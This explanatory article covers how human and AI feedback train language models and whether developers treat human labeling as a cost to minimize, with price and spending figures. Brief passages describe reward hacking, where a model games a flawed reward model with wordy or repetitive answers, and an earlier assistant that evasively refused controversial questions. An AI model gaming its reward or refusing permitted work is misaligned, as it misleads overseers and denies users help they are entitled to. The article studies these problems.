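# Human Feedback as a Cost to Minimize in AI Alignment

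## How human feedback trains a model and who gives it

Human feedback means people's judgments about what a model produces, including which of two answers is better, what a good answer would have looked like, and whether a reply is dangerous. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgments to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Collecting people's judgments takes money and time, and since about 2022 developers have used other models for a growing share of the judging.

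### One prompt, two answers

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining and what follows post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the limits of imitation. Good example answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is rarely one correct text for a model to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this.

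Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice, stored with the prompt and both answers, is a preference label. The people developers pay to make such choices are called raters, annotators or labelers.

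A preference label doesn't show whether the person chose an answer for the correct name, the caution or the fuller sentence. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the textbook's chapter on collecting labels, that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong, if one is less wrong than the other. Raters often use a finer scale than a choice between A and B. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale doesn't allow ties. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used eight points in its early work but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, which discarded the strength of the rater's preference.

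### From labels to a score

No developer can have a person read every answer that a model writes during training. The labels therefore go into a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, swapping the part that outputs words for one that outputs a score. They then train it so that its scores predict the raters' choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

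$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5. The difference is 2, and $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is about 0.88, so the predicted chance that a rater picks Ramaphosa is 88%. Equal scores would give 50%. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* shows that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would therefore also give 88%, so a score of 11.5 is meaningful only relative to the other answer's score.

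Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. When that probability is 88%, this penalty is about 0.13. If the reward model had scored the two answers the other way round, it would have given the rater's choice only a 12% chance, the penalty would be about 2.13, and training would push roughly seven times as strongly to change the gap between the scores. Over many thousands of labels, these adjustments produce a scoring function that also covers prompts and answers no rater has seen.

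In its standard form, the formula assumes that all raters share one underlying scale of preference. Liu and colleagues observe that in practice raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. If half the raters like cautious answers and half find them tiresome, the reward model learns a blend of the two preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the scores and make the finished model a poor fit for the population it should serve. Some researchers now give each rater a reliability parameter or fit separate rewards for separate groups. The developer must still decide whose preferences the model should follow when they conflict.

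### The training update

With a reward model in hand, the developer returns to the language model. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The early large systems mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The quantity it tries to maximize has two parts:

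$$\text{average reward} - \tau \times \text{drift from the starting model}$$

Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\tau$ sets how heavily training penalizes it. The ideal solution multiplies the model's starting probability for each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the model began equally likely to answer Zuma or Ramaphosa, and the scores differ by 2 as before, training with $\tau = 1$ would ideally leave Ramaphosa about 7 times as likely as Zuma. Halving $\tau$ would raise the ratio to about 55.

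A small $\tau$ thus gives the reward model and its mistakes more influence. The reward model is an estimate from a limited set of labels, so optimizing hard against it tends to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among its usual symptoms. The drift penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the errors in the reward model that cause it.

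Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It still needs those labels, which become less useful as the model changes. According to Lambert, the most useful labels compare answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing style. Developers therefore tend to collect labels in rounds. Meta collected them in 14 rounds for Llama 2.

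### Where a model can take the rater's place

The Bradley–Terry formula does not depend on who made the choice, so a language model can take the human rater's place. Developers call the resulting judgments AI feedback, and training on them is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The developer gives a capable model, the model judge, a prompt and two answers marked A and B, and instructs it to pick the better one. Early on, developers read off which letter the judge gave the higher probability. Now the judge usually writes out some reasoning first. Its pick is then used to train the reward model exactly as a person's would be. People still choose the judge and write its instructions, and many developers keep some human labels as an anchor because, as Liu and colleagues note, bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort the objective the trained model learns.

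The judge's instructions can be a constitution, a written set of principles. Anthropic introduced this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes its two parts. In one, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against a principle such as "Is the answer encouraging violence?", rewrites it, and repeats the process with other principles. The final version becomes a fine-tuning example. In the other, a model judge compares two answers against a principle, and its choices become preference labels.

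In Constitutional AI, people write one text to guide the many individual judgments used in training, instead of making those judgments themselves. The current text is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude. Its list of authors includes "several Claude models", so the principles are no longer purely human work. Anthropic also still uses human ratings, which its public notice on training lists alongside prepared examples and Constitutional AI.

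A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a model judge applies to each answer to a single prompt, whereas a constitution covers everything a model does. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on mysteries of the ancient world. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five are softer principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail. A template for science questions instead calls for 7 to 20 criteria with numerical weights, from 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. If the developer adds up the weights, an answer that meets two criteria worth 5 and one worth 2 but falls into a pitfall worth −1 earns 11 points, and training favors it over an answer that earns 8.

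That science template is an instruction to a language model, which writes the rubric from a question and a reference answer. A model may therefore write the rubric, apply it and learn from the result. Before that, people write the questions, supply or approve the reference answers, and write the instructions for drafting the rubric. For professional subjects such as medicine, experts also write rubrics by hand.

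Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the result. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Instructions with a checkable condition can also produce training data without a judge. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the condition and once without it, then marks the poem that meets the condition as preferred and the other as rejected. This produces a preference label without anyone judging either poem.

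Automatic checks shift the human work to preparing problems, correct solutions and tests, and a mistake in any of these becomes a mistake in the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail check captures a narrow notion of quality and does not measure helpfulness, safety or tone. They regard such checks as a complement to RLHF.

### Who the raters are

Some laboratories hire raters themselves, but much of the work goes through vendors such as Scale AI. The laboratory writes detailed instructions covering priorities and difficult cases. OpenAI published the ones it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The vendor finds and schedules the workers, then returns the labels. According to Lambert, these typically arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The early batches serve partly to clear up misunderstandings, and the laboratory expects to discard more of them than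 of later ones. For sought-after subjects such as mathematics and programming, it has to book workers weeks ahead.

The people at the end of this chain have very different backgrounds. General crowd workers compare everyday answers or try to provoke harmful ones. Physicians, lawyers, programmers and scientists judge or write material that a layperson could not assess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers the company engages through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "experienced professionals" who created data representing real-world knowledge work, but does not name their professions.

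Ordinary users also give feedback, mostly without pay, when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies that a chatbot shows side by side. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists users along with "human trainers and researchers" as sources of training data.

### How people and models divide the work in 2026

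Models have taken over some of these jobs far more completely than others. They now write most of the example answers for fine-tuning. Lambert thinks strong models write better answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Preference labels come from both people and models. Academic studies report that the two kinds of label perform about equally well, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human labels as an advantage over competitors. NVIDIA combines human labels from Scale AI with feedback from models. In testing, models score answers in bulk, while people still create the benchmarks and the ground truth, meaning the answers that developers accept as correct. In training, people now work largely on writing prompts, which determine what subjects a model practices on, and on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

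Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses the proportion of human to AI feedback it uses, so outside figures for the human share are estimates. Both companies report using training data from other models, and OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among those that generated data for GPT-6 Astra. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

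## What it means to treat feedback as a cost

For each judgment that training needs, a developer can pay a person or run a model. One way to choose is to treat human feedback as an interchangeable input, like electricity or disk space, and buy no more of it than the job requires. On this cost view, developers should reduce the money, rater time and waiting that feedback involves as far as measured performance allows.

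Under the cost view, a developer picks a number of human labels, $h$, and a number of AI labels, $a$, so as to

$$\text{minimize } c_h h + c_a a \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(h,a) \ge q$$

Here $c_h$ and $c_a$ are the prices of one human label and one AI label, $Q$ is the trained model's score on the developer's tests, and $q$ is the score the developer wants. Human labels enter the calculation only through their price and their effect on the score. "Interchangeable" therefore means that if either 1,000 human labels or 50,000 AI labels would reach $q$, the developer has no reason besides price to favor one set over the other. It doesn't mean that one AI label is as good as one human label.

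Researchers seldom state the view in this form. In their papers, they usually report a fact about prices, aim to use fewer human labels, or aim to do without people, and readers can easily mistake support for one of these for support for the others.

### A fact and two aims

Human labels cost money. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) both call them "expensive and time-consuming", and the second adds that in an area like medical assistance each label may require expert knowledge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a human label cost about 8 cents and a model's about a tenth of a cent. But this difference in price doesn't determine what a developer should do about it.

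Work on efficiency aims to get the same result from fewer human labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* seeks to "minimize the number of queries to human labelers while maintaining reward model quality." A reward model learns more from some comparisons than others, so an algorithm chooses which pairs of answers to send to people. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly aims to reduce the demand for human feedback and the workload of annotators. Both methods still rely on human raters, who answer fewer questions.

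The replacement aim is to remove people from the process. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) note that good preference labels are expensive and call RLHF's dependence on them an obstacle to using it at scale. They conclude that AI feedback is a viable alternative that "does not depend on human annotation." Their experiment replaced people only in labeling the training pairs. They still checked the model judge against existing human labels and relied on human evaluators to decide which of the trained models was better.

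Researchers have tried to train image generators without human preference labels or a model judge to replace them. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) uses real images as the preferred examples and generated or altered images as the rejected ones. One motive is to avoid the effort of manual labeling. Another is that the images people usually compare come straight from a model with no explicit quality control, which would be a problem even if labeling took no effort.

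Human labels cost money, but that supports the efficiency aim only if whatever a developer loses with the missing labels is worth less than the money saved. Replacement requires a stronger premise, that the last human labels are as dispensable as the first. Success at the efficiency aim weakens the financial case for replacement. If a better algorithm cuts the need from 200,000 human labels to 20,000 at the same price per label, the labeling bill falls by 90%. Dismissing the remaining raters can then save at most the other 10%, and those raters are now answering the questions that the algorithm selected as most informative.

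### The motives behind Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which used a model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness, looks like a clear case of the replacement aim. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give four motives for it in *Constitutional AI*, some of which are unrelated to money. To tell whether a motive treats feedback as a cost, it helps to ask whether it would still apply if human labels were free and instant.

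Developers who rely on human feedback have to collect new labels when they change what they want from a model. A constitution lets them iterate faster, because they can edit a principle and have the model judge relabel the data. This advantage would disappear if they could collect human labels instantly.

Even if human labels were free, the wish to get rid of evasive answers would remain. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic (2023) repeated the point in a short summary of the method, saying that an assistant that answers everything with "I can't answer that" is harmless but useless. More labels of this kind would have reinforced the habit. This is a reason to want different labels,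 which people can also supply. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

Transparency would still be a reason to use fewer labels even if labels were free. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of them, and even when a company publishes them, nobody can read them all and work out their combined effect. Free labels would only increase the number. Constitutional AI used on the order of ten principles. These don't make the whole process readable, though, because the training signal comes from a model's interpretation of them. Bai and colleagues warn that automating more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and they had models write out their reasoning to make those decisions easier to follow.

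The remaining motive, which they call scaling supervision, is only partly about cost. They thought AI supervision might be more efficient than collecting human feedback. They also expected models to match or exceed human ability at more and more tasks, and raters could not supervise work they can't follow, even if they worked for free.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" aims to make human supervision more efficient and tests replacing part of it, but disowns full replacement as a goal. It describes cutting human input to an extreme as a way of finding out whether such methods work, and the experiment kept human labels for helpfulness. The longer-term goal was to make human supervision "as efficacious as possible" rather than to remove it. The paper even calls for more human input on the principles, which were chosen in a fairly ad hoc way and which it says a larger set of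 stakeholders should redevelop.

Commentators have been less careful to distinguish cost from other objections to human feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the method, presents the complaint that thousands of ratings are expensive and slow together with the complaint that they leave an AI's ethics to "random crowdworkers." The second complaint is about who should decide a model's ethics, which cheaper crowdworkers would not settle.

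### Learning more from each label

Sample efficiency is how much a model learns per label. Improving it doesn't determine how many labels to buy, so research on it doesn't necessarily treat feedback as a cost to minimize, even though researchers often cite the price of labels.

In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported an unusually large gain in efficiency in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, earlier methods of choosing comparisons had improved efficiency by a factor of 2 to 5. In the team's method, a language model with about nine billion parameters writes sixteen answers to each prompt. The reward model includes a hundred small add-on networks that each predict how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to another. The algorithm asks the rater about the pair on which these predictions disagree most, because that choice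 should be the most informative. After every 64 choices, it updates both the reward model and the language model, and the next questions concern answers from the updated language model.

In one example, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The algorithm avoids pairs of answers like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", the least informative pair, because a rater who chooses between them tells the developer almost nothing. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

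With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million choices it would match standard RLHF with a billion. They got that figure by fitting a curve to the measured results and extending it, in the case of standard RLHF to thousands of times as many labels as they had. A reward model simulated the choices, so no human raters took part. That model was built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, and it also scored the results. The tenfold gain is therefore in learning one model's imitation of human preferences. The team expects it to carry over to people because the simulator's behavior is far more complex than that of the model being trained.

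Suppose it does carry over, and a developer has been paying for 200,000 labels. The developer could buy 20,000 and get the same model for a tenth of the money. It could keep buying 200,000 and get a better model. Or it could buy 20,000 and pay ten times as much for each, which might mean hiring specialists instead of crowdworkers, or paying for an hour of thought instead of six minutes. Only the first choice treats feedback as a cost to minimize. The algorithm is equally useful for all three choices, so a paper on sample efficiency is not by itself evidence that its authors want to spend less on people.

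### Work too hard to judge

Scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise work that is too hard for them to judge unaided, is also related to the cost view, but it would matter just as much if raters were free. If a flawed proof is so convincing that each rater has only a 40% chance of spotting the flaw, a developer who asks 101 raters to judge it independently will get a correct majority only about 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely because each one is more likely than not to miss the flaw.

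The two problems are easy to confuse because developers respond to both by bringing in a model. The difference is whether the model helps a person judge or judges in the person's place. Asghari and colleagues list AI-assisted feedback as a direction for future work, separate from their own efficiency gains. As answers become too complex to compare, a person might instead check a model's explanation of why one answer is better. They also point to debate, a 2018 proposal in which two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.

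*PrivacyAlign* (2026) is a modest working example of using AI to improve human judgments. Its raters look at two possible actions by an AI agent and mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or leaves out something the task needs. They also choose the better action and write down why. After a rater submits all this, the interface shows a model's comparison of the two actions, and the rater may revise. This order lets the comparison reveal an oversight without influencing the rater's first judgment. At least two people label each training item, and at least three label each test item. This process costs more than collecting a single click on A or B, but the researchers were willing to pay for better judgments.

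### Hard cases

A laboratory might replace people with a model for everyday comparisons and spend the savings on physicians to provide another kind of label. Does that laboratory treat human feedback as a cost?

A laboratory that pays physicians for labels may still hold the cost view. It may have hired them because their labels raise its test scores most per dollar. In that case it is still solving the minimization above, and it will let them go once a model judge reaches the same scores for less money. If it would keep some of them even then, perhaps because it doubts that its tests catch bad medical advice, it has a reason that isn't in the formula, and it doesn't hold the cost view.

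The tool in *onPanda* (2026) is easier to classify because its aim is purely efficiency, making raters faster. Annotators correct a model's answer at the exact word or word fragment where it goes wrong, which yields an average of 7.43 preference pairs per prompt. Ranking four answers yields 6, one for each possible pairing, and editing a finished answer yields about one. The evaluation compares median annotation times and also reports the mean, as a measure of "total human cost." Time is the only human cost considered, and the tool still needs an annotator.

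In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a small model learns from a set of human labels and then labels the much larger remainder of the data. Its developers can reuse it for new data, so the share of labels that come from people shrinks with every use. This comes close to replacing people, who provide only the initial labels.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many cheaper AI labels, but it uses the human labels to measure the AI's bias. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people do. If the developer sets $h$ to zero, there is nothing to measure the bias against. Someone who holds the cost view can accept this and pay for the smallest human sample that measures the bias well enough, so the cost view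 doesn't always lead to replacing human feedback entirely.

A company can replace human raters with a model without treating their feedback as a cost. If it uses the model to spare raters from violent material, it would have the same reason to do so even if they worked for free.

### Where the preference comes from

Machine learning researchers valued efficiency before anyone trained a chatbot on preference labels. The main evidence comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), which examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and marked every property the paper presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified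 59 distinct values.

Pairs of coders independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed 87.0% of the time on which values a sentence expressed. Fuzzy kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45 for the values found in each paper, which counts as moderate. The coders agreed much more closely on which values were more common. The percentages are best read as approximate. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 version of the study, in which 87% of papers value performance. The published version puts that share at 96%, though performance ranks first in both.

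Efficiency appeared in 84% of the papers. Birhane and colleagues counted speed, low cost, and savings in energy, memory, data or labels as efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency, or about 13 of the 100, also valued needing few resources. The rest mostly valued efficiency as a way to scale up, by running a larger model or using a larger dataset with the same means. Birhane and colleagues compare this to Jevons's paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource often raises total consumption of it. If the pattern holds for human feedback, cheaper labels could lead developers to buy more of them, whereas a rater worried about replacement would expect them to buy fewer.

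The study also found that ties to corporations nearly doubled between the two periods, to 79% of papers. Birhane and colleagues argue that efficiency, when it means scale, favors whoever already has the most computing power. That argument is consistent with the rise in corporate ties, but this doesn't show that corporate money produced the preference for efficiency. The latest papers in the sample date from 2019, so the sample reflects habits that researchers later brought to human feedback, not their opinions of raters.

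Treating feedback as a cost may be a habit that sustains itself. Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes how a dominant type of model, such as deep learning, shapes what researchers work on, and how social and political values affect which type comes to dominate. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* draws on this work to argue that prizing a measure steers later research toward it. Something similar could happen with labels. If reviewers reward a team for matching a benchmark with half as many labels, the next team has a reason to compete on label count. The number of labels is also easy to plot on an axis, as Asghari and colleagues do, while a rater's skill has no obvious scale.

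Such values don't dictate every decision. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) found that medical imaging researchers gave detailed justifications both for using foundation models (large general-purpose models) and for avoiding them.

### Doesn't every field economize?

One could reply that all this describes ordinary engineering. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) give this reply some support in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labeled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten research values, then used word lists to detect the same values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer architecture and operating systems stand out for efficiency and performance, while computer vision, an AI field, stands out for performance, generalizability and novelty. So an interest in efficiency isn't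 peculiar to AI research, and older fields may have more of it. However, the ten values include efficiency but not scalability, so the totals don't distinguish researchers who want to use less from those who want to do more.

The reply is correct but limited. Nobody objects to an operating system running faster, and asking a rater to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." wastes the rater's time and the developer's money. Critics need to make the narrower claim that the preference leads developers to choose badly by standards they would accept themselves.

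*Label from Somewhere* (2026) makes one such argument, that annotation pipelines "optimise for consensus and scale" and so erase the subjective judgments that alignment depends on. If this is correct, a developer that collapses many raters' views into one cheap label discards part of what it paid for. A defender of the cost view can answer that the developer should then measure the loss and add it to $Q$. The dispute is then about whether developers do this and whether they can.

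One way to find out whether a preference for low cost distorts the choice of training method would be to hold out a test that nobody used when making that choice, such as a specialist review of how the model's advice turned out months later. Researchers could then compare models that tied on the usual tests, one trained on cheap labels and the other on expensive ones. If the model trained on cheap labels regularly does worse on the held-out test, the preference has been distorting choices. If the models still tie, choosing the cheaper labels was right, at least for that kind of task. A second experiment could study the researchers by showing reviewers two proposals with the same total cost and expected gain, one that cuts the number of labels and one that trains the raters better. Because the costs are equal, a consistent preference for cutting labels would be hard to explain as a wish to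 save money.

Birhane et al. and Jiang et al. counted what researchers praise in their papers, but did not observe anyone choosing between a cheap label and a good one. There is also some evidence on the other side. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still value their human labels highly, which would be odd if a cheaper substitute could replace them.

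## What human feedback costs in money

The best-known price comparison between human and AI labels takes up half a page. In an appendix to their paper, Lee and colleagues priced a single preference label, for which someone reads a Reddit post and picks the better of two summaries. The post and summaries average 304 words together. In 2023, Google Cloud's labeling service charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A human label therefore costs

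$$304 \times \frac{0.11}{50} \approx 0.67 \text{ dollars}$$

For the AI label they used the price of GPT-4, which was then $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The judge reads 830 tokens and writes 61 tokens of reasoning. It does this twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because a judge's choice can depend on which summary comes first:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx 0.06 \text{ dollars}$$

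Neither number is what the experiment actually spent on labeling. The AI price is for GPT-4, but Google's own PaLM 2 did the labeling. The human price is the list price a customer pays, not what a rater earns, and it rises with the number of words regardless of how hard the choice is. Lee and colleagues also say they left out the cost of training raters, the difference in price between experts and crowd workers, and the cost of setting up the model's labeling. Counting training and expertise would widen the gap between the two prices, while counting setup would narrow it.

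The price of a label also doesn't include the cost of checking the finished model. To compare their finished models, Lee and colleagues had people judge about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each set. A developer who switches to a model judge and still wants this human check has to pay for it separately.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found a much wider gap at the Chinese company Tencent. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. Having three people compare one pair cost ¥6.3. The researchers put the human cost per prompt at about ¥150, although 36 pairs at that rate would cost ¥227. Either figure is hundreds of times the ¥0.32 that GPT-3.5 Turbo cost for the same job. But the model judged some tasks poorly, and fewer than half of its labels on multiple-choice questions were correct. The team then had it check the answers against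 known solutions, which raised the price by only ¥0.03. That increase doesn't include the cost of the solutions, which people may have to write when the data is private.

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for a label from a model such as GPT-4o. He expects the gap to grow because human labor costs about the same from year to year while models get better and cheaper.

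| Task | Human label | AI label | Human price divided by AI price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | about 11 | Lee and colleagues |
| Comparing nine answers to one prompt | about ¥150 | ¥0.32 | about 470 | Li and colleagues |
| Labeling hate speech on TikTok | about $0.08 | about $0.001 | about 80 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Choosing between two answers, 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 | Lambert |

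The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend, but the model is at least ten times cheaper in every row.

### Who could afford to experiment

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know which of five labeling instructions produces the best model, and needs 20,000 labels for each. Human labels at $1 each would cost $100,000, while AI labels at one cent each would cost $1,000. Few students can spend $100,000, so most could not run the experiment without AI labels.

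The best argument for cheap labels is that they let more people do research. Lambert writes that the difference in price between AI and human labels opened RLHF research to "an entire population of people previously priced out." He credits UltraFeedback, the first prominent set of AI preference labels, with setting off the wave of research on direct preference optimization. Low prices also let researchers test models far more often than they could if people had to score every answer. Critics who object that AI labels are worse than human ones have to account for the research that would not exist without the cheaper labels.

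The price of human labels may have skewed what researchers know about them, since a team that can't afford the labels can't measure what they add. Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over models in real products. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add people as a project grows.

### Spending on people rose anyway

In June 2025, Garrett Lord, the head of the data vendor Handshake, said that each leading AI company was spending around $1 billion a year on human data and that budgets were growing (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, TIME). Lord sells such data and has a reason to describe a booming market. If he is right, the growth would suggest that the companies wanted more than the same labels for less money, since that alone should have reduced their spending on people.

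Mercor, a competitor that hires professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models. These figures are from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of a financial document that The Information reported on. By June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, about two-thirds of which would go to contractors. That fits with The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year.

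Totals for the whole industry are much less certain. *Feeding the machine*, a report on the data business, says there are no good statistics and gives rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion a year, nearly all from about five companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American vendors.

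These sums cover much more than people choosing between two answers. They also pay for example solutions, rubrics and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores it. According to SemiAnalysis, vendors hire developers to copy the interfaces of websites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. The developers who build them aren't giving feedback, and the published totals don't show how much of the money goes to preference labels.

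### Cheaper labels, more expensive people

Costs have risen partly because laboratories now buy different work. Scale AI began by paying workers in low-income countries pennies per task to label images or answer simple questions. Perrigo reports that by 2025 the most lucrative data came from people with PhDs who wrote down every step of solving a problem. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about professionals who train models, attributes the shift to work that no program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work.

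The hourly rates reflect this. In the same feature, a recruiter approaches a copywriter about work starting at $45 an hour. About 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, another vendor, earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120, according to ForkLog. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But advertised rates are a poor guide to what most people take home. Mercor's $4 million a day averages about $133 for each of its 30,000 contractors, which an attorney paid $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes.

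Cheap AI labels may have helped to raise spending on experts. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour spends three hours writing a legal question, a reference answer and a rubric, and the model in training then attempts the question 1,000 times. If the lawyer also graded every attempt, at six minutes each, the grading would cost $40,000. If an AI judge applies the rubric instead, the lawyer's bill stays at $1,200, or $1.20 per attempt. A laboratory that would not pay the higher price might hire the lawyer at the lower one.

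The cost of compute gives developers another reason to pay more for training tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment vendors and found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. They also cite an estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, and warn that a cheap, poor task might waste that compute.

Suppose a $500 task is usable 60% of the time and a $1,500 task 95% of the time. Adding $2,400 of compute to each brings the cheaper task to $2,900, or $4,833 per usable task, and the more expensive one to $3,900, or $4,105 per usable task. A developer who wants to minimize total cost should therefore pay three times as much for the human part. These success rates are invented, but they show that laboratories that spend more on people may still see human feedback as a cost to minimize, and may only have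 started counting the full cost of a bad label.

Competition also raises prices. Two founders told Barber and Denain that laboratories pay four to five times as much for a task if the vendor agrees not to sell it to anyone else. The human work is the same, so the extra money pays for keeping the task from rivals.

### Is human data more expensive than compute?

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes the cost of alignment as modest relative to pretraining. It says that collecting the data and running the training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

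Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for 2024. They added up the estimated revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and the compute cost of training that year's top models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

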